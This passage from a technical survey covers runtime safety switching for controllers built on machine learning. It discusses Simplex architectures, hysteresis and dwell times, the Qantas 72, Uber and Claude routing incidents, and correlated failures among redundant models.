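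Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. Under these conditions the stored plan is always safe, because the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the system carries out its first command. The proof assumes that the module has an accurate model of the system, since an unsafe plan could otherwise pass the check. In the braking example, a module that calculated with a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a slippery road would accept plans that end in a crash.

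A module that rejects every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers prove a second one about *transparency*. The primary stays in full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback therefore causes unnecessary switches but does not cause accidents.

They tested the method on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly at 807 feet per second towards its centre. The primary simply sends each aircraft straight across, so without intervention they would collide. The fallback uses neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers encounters between two aircraft, and the researchers adapted it to larger groups without verifying the result. They compared Black-Box Simplex,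 with a required separation of 1,500 feet, with using the networks' advice directly:

| Aircraft | Diameter of the circle | Closest distance, networks directly | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed a near miss, which the researchers define as a separation of less than 500 feet. With four, the networks kept the aircraft more than three times as far apart as required, causing larger detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required. With 15 aircraft, this produced a pattern similar to a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

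The margin in the last case was only half a foot. The module lets the primary use all the space up to the limit, so designers have to build any allowance for wind or inaccurate positions into the limit or the check. Mehmood and colleagues tried building it into the check for seven simple robots, whose motion follows linear equations. Calculating all the positions that the robots might reach took about two milliseconds. The F-16 equations are nonlinear, and 15 aircraft have 240 state variables in total. The researchers doubt that an existing reachability tool could handle that many, and the F-16 tests they describe don't include uncertainty.

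Computing time could also be a problem. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system decides every two seconds. If one processor simulated the 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight per decision. Crossing the circle takes almost two minutes, so longer plans would need parallel processing or a faster simulation. If the check timed out, the stored plan would keep the aircraft safe but might leave them circling instead of reaching their destinations.

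### Simplex with deep learning on real machines

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies Simplex to two physical systems controlled by neural networks. Each network runs on Linux in one virtual machine, while the fallback and the decision module run in another on the same computer. A crash or cyber-attack in the first virtual machine should therefore leave the second working.

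The first system is a Furuta pendulum, a rod attached to an arm that a motor swings to keep the rod upright. The primary is a small neural network trained in simulation, and the fallback is a standard linear controller. The decision module calculates *x*ᵀ*Px* from the angles and speeds of the rod and arm and switches to the fallback when the result reaches 1. In a demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, and the network drove it towards falling over. The module switched to the fallback, which rebalanced the pendulum, and then returned control to the network once the value fell below 0.1.

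In the journal version, Nesti and colleagues (2026) report that the network's answer took up to 3.976 milliseconds to arrive in 10,000 measurements, including communication between the two virtual machines. The control period is 4 milliseconds, so the slowest answer met the deadline by only 0.024 milliseconds. An answer in a later test could miss it, but the module also checks for missing answers, so it can switch to the fallback when the network is late.

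Unlike the Simplex rule, the module tests the current state instead of the states that the network could produce before the next check, so a single bad command could in principle take the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the module reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They never saw such a failure in their experiments. They also simulated the fallback from many points on the ellipsoid's boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered the pendulum every time, though they note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

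Their second system is a four-wheeled rover that drives itself along a corridor. Ten times a second, a laser scanner measures the distance ahead and at 45 degrees to either side. As the rover nears a wall or obstacle, the module limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, then stops it until a person allows it to continue. The researchers found the distances that trigger each step by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor in ways that were hard to model.

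They tested the zones in three ways:

- The rover drove at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s and stopped without hitting it.
- When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the module ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds.
- In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s, the zones limited the speed, and the rover finished its 20-metre course without a collision or an emergency stop.

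The last result, a successful run under attack, does not show that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s. Nesti and colleagues made these zones small because the corridor is only two metres wide and larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They justify the size by saying that the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit. The front zones were tested only on that floor, and a more slippery one could require longer distances, as it does for the car.

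### Several fallbacks and a region for each context

A single region that suits every road is smaller than it needs to be on most of them. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead calculate many regions before deployment and combine the relevant ones during operation. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of a planned path. Whether its fallback can recover from a given position and heading depends on how sharply the path bends.

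The researchers divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, they divide the robot's possible states into cells and use reachability analysis to test whether the fallback can bring the robot back from every state in a cell without leaving the one-metre limit. If they can't prove this for a cell, they split it and test the parts. This takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. During operation, the robot checks which curvature ranges occur on the stretch of path it could cover during a recovery. A state counts as recoverable if it is recoverable in all of those ranges. The resulting region is never smaller than one that must work for every possible curvature, and is often larger.

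The robot also has two fallbacks. The slow one drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the fast one drives at 1.5 m/s. The primary keeps control as long as its next command leads to a state from which at least one fallback can recover. Otherwise, the robot rejects the command and switches to the fallback that qualified most recently. It may change to the fast fallback during the recovery, once the state is inside that fallback's region.

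Jäger and colleagues first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations as the calculated regions. They reversed the primary's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per setting, and the robot always stayed within the one-metre limit. With both fallbacks, the primary kept control until the robot was 0.44 metres off the path on average, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slow fallback and 0.39 metres with only the fast one. The gain is small, and the result with only the slow fallback isn't fully comparable because the primary also drove more slowly in that test.

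In this simulation it was enough for the decision module to look one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds. On the real robot it was not. The researchers sent it around three circular tracks of different curvature and injected faults at random. The table gives the largest distance from the path on any of the tracks:

| Time the module looks ahead | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
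| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The calculated regions assume that the robot immediately moves as commanded, but real wheels slip and motors take time to respond. A longer look-ahead compensates for this by triggering the switch earlier. With a half-second look-ahead, each fallback kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but using both led to three violations in the tests on two of the tracks, which occurred when the robot switched directly to the fast fallback. Adding a second fallback can therefore make a system less safe if the calculated regions are wrong.

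The 0.75 seconds that worked come from experiments, so the proof no longer covers the real robot. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delay in the calculation, so that the proof would cover the safety margin again. The robot must also estimate the path's curvature correctly, but the estimate used on the real robot averages over many points to reduce noise and can underestimate how sharp a sudden bend is.

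The method is fast enough for a small computer. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of a 50-millisecond control period. In a final test, a neural network trained on a human driver's commands steered the robot along an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for about a second at most. Because these runs seldom triggered the fallbacks, the runs with injected faults are stronger evidence about safety.

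### What this offers a classifier

Simplex only has to check whether the system can still recover after carrying out the primary's command, not whether the command is correct. A classifier by itself has no physical state to recover. If it labels a stop sign as a speed limit, checking a region around the current state won't reveal the error.

The approach becomes useful when the label controls something that has a state, such as a drone that uses a detector to check whether its landing area is empty. Suppose the drone descends at 5 m/s, can slow down at 2.5 m/s², takes half a second to react and must stay at least three metres above the ground if somebody is there. It travels 2.5 metres before reacting and another 5 metres while stopping, so it can safely break off the landing only above 10.5 metres. At 1 m/s it needs just 0.7 metres to react and stop, so the limit falls to 3.7 metres. A slower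 descent therefore gives the detector more time and a closer view before the landing becomes irreversible.

The recoverable region gives the last moment at which a correction can help, but the drone still needs a sign that one is necessary. If the detector misses a person in every image, the drone keeps descending past 3.7 metres. Likewise, if the car in the braking example relies on a neural network to find obstacles and the network misses one, the decision module has no distance to compare with 44 metres. This is one reason Nesti and colleagues base the rover's safety zones on laser distances and use the camera only for the primary.

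In systems that don't control vehicles, designers can also make the consequences of a label reversible. A spam filter that moves messages to a folder for 30 days, instead of deleting them at once, gives the user time to recover a message that was mislabeled. A bank could likewise hold a suspicious payment for a day instead of rejecting it. The delay inconveniences legitimate customers, and it helps only if a person or a second check finds the mistake within the day.

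## Switching back, and the timers that prevent rapid switching

After switching to a fallback, the selector needs a rule for returning to the primary. The simplest rule uses the same limit in both directions, so the primary returns as soon as the selection signal crosses back over it. If the signal stays near the limit, the system can switch back and forth many times a second, which engineers call *chattering*. Designers prevent this with a gap between two limits, a minimum time in each mode, or a lock that only a person can release. All three make the selector slower to react and rely on an assumption about how long a fault or false alarm lasts.

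### A gap between two limits

Suppose the landing drone hovers at exactly 20 metres, the height at which its selector changes detectors. Its altimeter takes ten readings a second, whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of half a metre. Each reading is equally likely to be above or below 20 metres, so it has a 50% chance of falling on the opposite side from the previous one. The selector therefore changes detectors about five times a second, although the drone is not moving.

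With hysteresis, the drone could change to the low-altitude detector below 19 metres and return to the medium-altitude one only above 21. A reading must then be wrong by two standard deviations to cause a switch:

| Switch down below | Switch up above | Average time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 m | 0.2 seconds |
| 19 m | 21 m | 4.4 seconds |
| 18.5 m | 21.5 m | 74 seconds |
| 18 m | 22 m | 53 minutes |

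The last two rows differ by only half a metre at each end because large random errors are rare. Real altimeter errors often persist over several readings, so engineers should measure the noise before they choose the gap.

Both detectors must work throughout the gap, so limits of 18 and 22 metres require their operating conditions to overlap by four metres. The gap also delays the switch. A drone descending at 2 m/s changes detectors at 18 metres, one second later than it would with a single limit of 20 metres.

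In a Simplex system, designers can put the whole hysteresis gap on the return side, as Nesti and colleagues did with their pendulum. The limit for switching to the fallback is then the same as it would be without hysteresis, so the gap keeps the fallback in control for longer but does not delay the switch to it.

### Hysteresis between competing models

A performance rule can chatter too, when two models have nearly equal scores. Control theorists met this problem in *supervisory control*, where a supervisor chooses among several controllers, each designed for a different possible behaviour of the machine. The supervisor keeps a running error score μ for each possibility, based on how well it predicts the machine's actual behaviour. In the version of hysteresis switching associated with Stephen Morse, João Hespanha and Daniel Liberzon, the supervisor keeps the current choice σ until some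 other choice *q* satisfies

(1 + *h*) · μ_*q* ≤ μ_σ

The supervisor then switches to the choice with the lowest score. The positive constant *h* sets the size of the gap. With *h* = 0.5, a current score of 10 and a rival's score of 8, the left side is 12, which is more than 10, so the supervisor keeps its current choice. If the rival's score is 6, the left side is 9 and the supervisor switches. Because the rule depends on the ratio of the scores, changing the units of the errors does not affect it.

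If the scores are positive and never decrease, the rule limits how often the supervisor can switch. The supervisor picks a choice when its score is the lowest and drops it when its score is at least 1 + *h* times the lowest, so the score must grow by at least that factor during each stay. Suppose all scores start at 1 and the best choice's score never exceeds 100. The supervisor can then pick another choice only while that choice's score is at most 100. With *h* = 0.5, it can pick each other choice at most 12 times, because 1.5 to the power of 12 is more than 100. With *h* = 0.1, the limit is 49.

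With the larger *h*, however, the supervisor may keep a choice whose score is almost one and a half times the best score. The limit on switching no longer holds if old errors fade from the scores, because the scores can then fall. Designers may still prefer fading scores for a machine whose behaviour changes, since the supervisor has to keep switching when the best controller changes.

### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

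Chattering between controllers can be dangerous even if each controller is safe by itself. A standard example has two quantities, *x* and *y*, that should both be zero. They could be a position error and a speed error. Under controller 1 they change at the rates

*x*′ = −*x* + 10*y*,  *y*′ = −100*x* − *y*

and under controller 2 at the rates

*x*′ = −*x* + 100*y*,  *y*′ = −10*x* − *y*

Under either controller alone, the state spirals in towards zero, and the spiral shrinks by 63% every second. But the spirals are stretched in different directions. Controller 1 turns a small *x* into a large *y* before it turns the *y* back into a small *x*, and controller 2 does the reverse. A selector that changes controllers whenever *x* or *y* reaches zero uses only the growing part of each spiral:

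| Time | Controller just used | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 s | 1 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 0.10 s | 2 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 0.15 s | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| 0.20 s | 2 | 82 | 0 |

The error grows to 82 times its original size in a fifth of a second. With either controller alone, it would have fallen to 0.82 times its original size.

A *dwell time*, the minimum time a chosen controller stays in use, prevents this. Suppose that under each controller the distance from zero after *t* seconds is at most *c* · exp(−λ*t*) times the starting distance. The constant *c* covers the temporary growth and λ is the rate of decay. Every stay then ends closer to zero than it began if it lasts longer than

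τ = ln(*c*)/λ

In the example, *c* is √10, or about 3.16, and λ is 1 per second, so τ is about 1.15 seconds. If every stay lasts at least 1.5 seconds, each one reduces the distance by at least 29%. The distance can still grow to about three times its starting value during a stay, so the designer has to allow for that.

A fixed dwell time also blocks urgent switches. Hespanha and Morse showed that limiting the average switching rate is enough. Their condition allows at most *N*₀ + *T*/τₐ switches in any period of length *T*, so *N*₀ permits a few switches in quick succession. The error still dies out in the long run if τₐ exceeds ln(*c*)/λ. The dwell time can also apply only to the fallback. In the example, the selector may leave the primary at any moment if each stay with the fallback lasts more than 2.3 seconds, which is long enough to offset the error growth under both controllers.

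These calculations assume that the primary is stable by itself. Nobody has shown this for a typical neural network, so in a Simplex system the fallback must also bring the machine well inside the recoverable region before the primary takes control again.

### What each delay costs

Many selectors also use a *confirmation time*, which is how long the signal must stay beyond the limit before the selector switches. This filters out brief false readings but delays necessary switches by the same amount. The car in the braking example travels at 20 m/s and needs 44 metres to stop on a dry road. If its selector waits for one second of continuous warning, the car travels 20 of those metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Raising the limit to 64 metres gives the car enough room to stop, but makes the fallback take over earlier at every approach.

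For this reason, delaying the return is usually safer than delaying the switch to the fallback. But while the selector waits, it keeps using a fallback that may be slower, less accurate or unsuited to new conditions. If the fallback fails during its minimum stay, the selector must be able to override the timer.

*Latching* means staying on the fallback until a person resets the system. It prevents chattering, but it also keeps the system on the fallback longer after a needless switch. Suppose a selector makes one needless switch every ten hours on average, and a technician resets the machine only between eight-hour shifts. The machine then spends about 31% of its working time on the fallback. If it returned automatically after a minute, it would spend less than 0.2% there. Latching makes sense when a fault is likely to come back or when someone should inspect the machine first. The person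 also needs a way to check whether the cause is gone, since a reset alone does not remove it.

### Planning the return

An automatic return to the primary usually depends on the present state. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) adds a planner that simulates what may happen after the return. It uses a simulated car with a neural network as the primary and a slower autopilot as the fallback.

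The two directions follow different procedures. To leave the primary, the system compares a quick estimate of each controller's speed and collision risk and takes the better one. To return, it simulates many possible futures over the next three stretches of road, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults. It scores each step by

*R* = α₁ · speed − α₂ · collision risk − α₃ · switching penalty

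The penalty grows with the number of previous switches and applies only to decisions about returning, so it can't discourage a switch to the fallback. Luo and colleagues set the first two weights to 1 and the third to 0.5. If at most six switches fit into the planning period and the car has already made three, the penalty lowers the score by 0.25, as much as a 25-percentage-point rise in the estimated collision risk would.

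Other rules prohibit switching back at intersections, at roundabouts and during lane changes. The idle controller also runs in the background for a while before it takes over, so it has up-to-date information about the car.

Each method drove each of four tracks 30 times. The table gives median travel times in seconds:

| Track | Primary only | Fallback only | No return | Return judged one step ahead | Planned return |
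|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | Never finished | 253 | 251 | 129 | 152 |
| Suburb | 92 | Never finished | Never finished | 108 | 111 |
| Freeway | 291 | 607 | 565 | 427 | 362 |
| Tunnel and city | 85 | 186 | 146 | 117 | 106 |

Allowing a return at all made the biggest difference. The version without a return never finished the suburban track, presumably because it stayed on a fallback that could not finish it either. Planning the return made the car faster on two tracks and slower on the other two, and reduced the average number of returns from 3.3 to 1.9 per run.

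The advantage of planning is clearer when sensors fail. Without faults, the car failed to finish 3 of 120 runs with the one-step rule and 1 with the planner. When the centre camera became permanently blocked during the run, these numbers rose to 33 and 6. On two of the tracks the planner then switched back slightly more times than the one-step rule, so its better result must come at least partly from choosing better moments to switch, not only from switching less often.

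With 500 simulated futures, planning a decision took 0.94 seconds on average, which is acceptable because the fallback drives in the meantime. With 100, it took 0.38 seconds, but the car switched more often and its safety score was slightly lower.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not verifiable. Switching in either direction relies on estimates learned from 111,800 simulations per controller, run on the same 50 road segments that make up their tracks. The results therefore don't show how well the planner would decide whether to switch back on unfamiliar roads. SOTER, an earlier framework, sets a stricter condition for switching back, which designers can check formally.

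### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a faulty sensor unit combined with a 1.2-second memory in the flight-control software.

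The software used the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers lower the nose automatically. Three units supplied the angle. For most quantities, the computers used the middle of three values, as the Boeing 777 does with its radio altimeters. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong too.

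The computers therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, with several safeguards:

1. They compared all three values 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as unit 1 or 2 differed too much, they stopped using current values and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the average of the current values once, without comparing the units and without limiting the size of the jump.
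4. They then returned to normal operation, in which a *rate limiter* allowed the value to change only gradually.

This handled the expected faults well:

| Error in unit 1 | Response | Effect on the value in use |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts longer than a second | Computers reject the unit before the memory ends | None |
| One short spike | Spike is over before the memory ends | None |
| Several short spikes, all over within 1.2 seconds | Memory covers them all | None |
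| A short spike, then another present at 1.2 seconds | Computers accept the second spike as valid | Large |

The memory was based on the assumption that after 1.2 seconds the error had either ended or led to the unit's rejection. Repeated spikes break this assumption because each can be too short for the one-second test to detect, while a later one is present at the moment the computers accept a value without checking it.

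On flight 72, unit 1 began sending spikes in all its data, probably because it sometimes labelled the value of one quantity as another. About two minutes later, two spikes in the angle of attack came 1.2 seconds apart. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike read 50.6, so the computers calculated an average of about 26 degrees. Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, ten degrees in the nose-down direction. The rate limiter prolonged the error because it let the false value fall only gradually after the spike had ended. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

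The aircraft descended 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely, and descended 400 feet. The pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. According to the ATSB, at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened.

Switching between the flight computers did not solve the problem, because the computer that took over ran the same algorithm and received the same spikes. Each computer had two channels that did the same calculation with samples taken at slightly different times. Their memory periods also ended at slightly different times, so the channels disagreed and the system treated the computer as faulty. The pilots reset one of the computers, following the procedure on their display, but it dropped out again at the second pitch-down. By then the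 faults had forced the system into a simpler mode without stall protection, which left only one of the two protective functions active and limited the second elevator movement to about six degrees.

Airbus had first used the smaller A320's algorithm, which had no memory. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus added the memory in the redesign that followed. It chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest time that the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring. It then required a fresh value before a new memory period could begin, which is why the computers took one without checking it.

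Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests all failed to reveal the flaw. The safety assessment included an uncontrollable nose-down command, but the only cause it identified was two units failing at the same time, with a calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. It had seen very few spikes on any one flight, and the unit manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes.

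A rough calculation shows why experience with occasional spikes was misleading. Suppose two spikes of 0.4 seconds occur at random times within an hour. The chance that the second is present when the first one's memory ends is about 1 in 4,500. If spikes begin every two seconds on average, the chance that one is present when a memory period ends is about 18%, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten periods is about 86%. A test with one or two spikes would almost never reveal the flaw unless somebody deliberately chose the 1.2-second interval.

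The accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB classified the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" and concluded that its frequency was within the certification limit for that class. One case in 28 million hours is about 36 times Airbus's own target of one in a billion, though a single event allows only a very rough estimate.

Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new software also checks for repeated swings in each unit's values and, if it finds them, rejects that unit for the rest of the flight. This latch prevents a unit with an intermittent fault from being switched back in, but it also means that a unit rejected after a brief disturbance is unavailable if another one fails later.

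### One second in a test car

In the Qantas case the software resumed using a signal too early, but a timer can also delay the response to a correct alarm. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

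Uber's engineers were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they added *action suppression*. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before. The suppression lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

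The timer was based on the assumptions that the alarm was probably false, that the operator was watching the road, and that a real emergency would allow a one-second delay. None of these was true in Tempe. A designer could have made the delay depend on the time left before impact, so that an alarm at 1.2 seconds triggered action immediately.

Removing the timer alone would probably not have saved the woman. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so it would have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier. Even if the car had braked at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² when the suppression began, about 22 metres from her, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. Another limit allowed the braking force to build up only gradually, which would have raised the impact speed to about 35 mph. The NTSB named the operator's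 distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors.

A second rule had used up most of the available time. Whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It classified the woman in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and after each change it had to start tracking her movement across the road again. The rule assumed that an object's earlier positions were no longer useful once its label changed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It also allowed the car to use maximum permitted braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

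### Requests that stayed on the wrong server

Remembering an earlier choice can also preserve a wrong one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in the service that runs its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, the service sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests.

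At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

The routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests were likely to go to the server that had answered the first one. Sticky routing can save work, because a server may reuse calculations from earlier in the conversation. It also prevents a conversation from moving back and forth between servers, much as a long dwell time would. It relies on the first choice being right, or at least on all the servers being equally good.

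Suppose every conversation has 20 requests. If the service chose a server afresh for each request and chose wrongly 0.8% of the time, about 15% of conversations would contain a bad answer, usually just one. With sticky routing, where every follow-up stays with the first server, only 0.8% of conversations would be affected, but all 20 answers in them would be bad. In both cases, an average of 0.8% of answers are bad.

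This pattern makes a fault harder to find. Anthropic reports that user complaints were contradictory and looked like random variation, and that its own tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company began deploying a corrected routing rule on 4 September and had it on all platforms by 18 September. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service. A sticky selector could use such tests to switch away early from a server whose answers fall below the usual standard, though the tests would have to distinguish a bad server from a difficult conversation.

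## When redundant models fail together

A selector can only choose among the answers its base models give. If all of them are wrong about an input, even an oracle selector passes on a wrong answer. A *common-cause failure* occurs when several redundant components fail together for the same reason. The reason can be physical, such as a power cut that stops two computers, or a mistake that both components contain.

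Engineers first used redundancy for hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical parts wear out independently, so spares can make a system much more reliable, but that redundancy does not automatically do the same for software. Two copies of a program or a neural network have the same design faults and fail on the same inputs. Designers therefore build different models and hope they will fail on different inputs.

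### Shared data and shared methods

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested this hope on small neural networks that read handwritten digits. All the networks in the table learned from the same 60,000 images. The last column gives the share of images that both networks would get wrong if their errors were independent.

| Pair of networks | Wrong alone | Agree on the same wrong digit | Both wrong if independent |
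|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different numerical precision | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.002% |
| Different designs | 0.42% and 1.60% | 0.19% | 0.007% |

In the first pair, the second network gave the same wrong answer on half of the images that the first got wrong. A system that accepted an answer only when both agreed would still be wrong on 0.21% of images and give no answer on another 0.46%. Using a different design for the second network helped little, because it still gave the same wrong answer on 45% of the images that the first got wrong. Doran and Reif also trained two networks of one design on separate halves of the training images and added their outputs. The pair was right on 99.57% of the test images, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on the full training set.

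On other tasks, using a different method can do more to reduce shared errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same small photographs. Two convolutional networks (a design made for images) had strongly correlated errors, but these correlated only weakly with the errors of other kinds of model. On house prices, two methods that both build decision trees made strongly correlated errors. The researchers also trained eight versions of one method, each missing a different item of information about the houses. Their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, evidently because the remaining items carried much of the same information. The training sets were small and the researchers did not try to maximise accuracy, so better models might share fewer of these errors, or their remaining errors might be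 mostly on hard cases.

### Inputs that are hard for every model

Models can share errors even if their developers have no contact and use different data, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a probability model of this effect in 1985. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a newly developed version fails on input *x*, which measures how difficult *x* is. Two versions developed separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

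P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the mean failure rate, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. A variance can't be negative, so two such versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often if some inputs are harder than others.

In each row of this table, a version fails on 1% of inputs on average:

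| Difficulty of the inputs | Variance | Both fail | Chance that the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every input | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 8.2% for a tenth of inputs, 0.2% for the rest | 0.000576 | 0.068% | 6.8% |
| 50% for one input in 50, 0% for the rest | 0.0049 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100% for one input in 100, 0% for the rest | 0.0099 | 1% | 100% |

In the second row, the probability that both versions fail is 0.01² + 0.000576 = 0.000676, almost seven times the figure for independent failures. The "both fail" column is also the error rate of an oracle selector with these two versions. In the last row it equals the error rate of a single version, so a fallback adds nothing. Adding more versions also helps less than independence would suggest. With the difficulties in the second row, three versions all fail on 0.0055% of inputs, 55 times the rate for independent failures.

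The formula assumes that both versions come from the same kind of development process, so that the same inputs are hard for both. If the processes differ, the variance is replaced by the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose one tenth of the inputs are hard for model A and a different tenth are hard for model B, and each model still fails on 8.2% of its hard inputs and 0.2% of the rest. They fail together on 0.0036% of inputs, about a third of the figure for independent failures. Models specialized for day and night could achieve this, whereas two general models trained on mostly daytime images would probably both do worse on night images.

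### The experiment with 27 programs

In *N-version programming*, an idea that dates from 1978, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The calculated benefit depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

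Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. According to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, each version went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level.

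Reliable programs make such a test sensitive. If every version failed on 100 of the million inputs, independence would predict 0.01 shared failures for any one pair. The 27 versions form 351 pairs, so it would predict about 3.5 shared failures over all of them, and a few dozen would be clear evidence against it. (These rates are illustrative.)

The result led to a long argument. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complain that some proponents of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. Their own conclusion applied only to the problem that the programmers had solved. One problem is enough to disprove the claim that separate development guarantees independent failures, but it doesn't show how much failures will overlap in programs for other problems, or that voting is useless. Voting can remove many errors even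 when the system is far less reliable than it would be if failures were independent.

That shortfall matters most where the required reliability is too high to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence in that range. At one joint failure per billion hours, a single test system would run for over 100,000 years, on average, before a joint failure occurred. A designer who claims such a figure by multiplying the failure rates of two versions is assuming independence, which did not hold in the 1986 experiment.

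### Programs written by language models

N-version programming stayed rare because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. But when one model writes every version, the versions no longer come from separate teams.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For example,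 two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share an average of 0.4 failures. If they fail the same two tests, the overlap is three standard deviations above that average.

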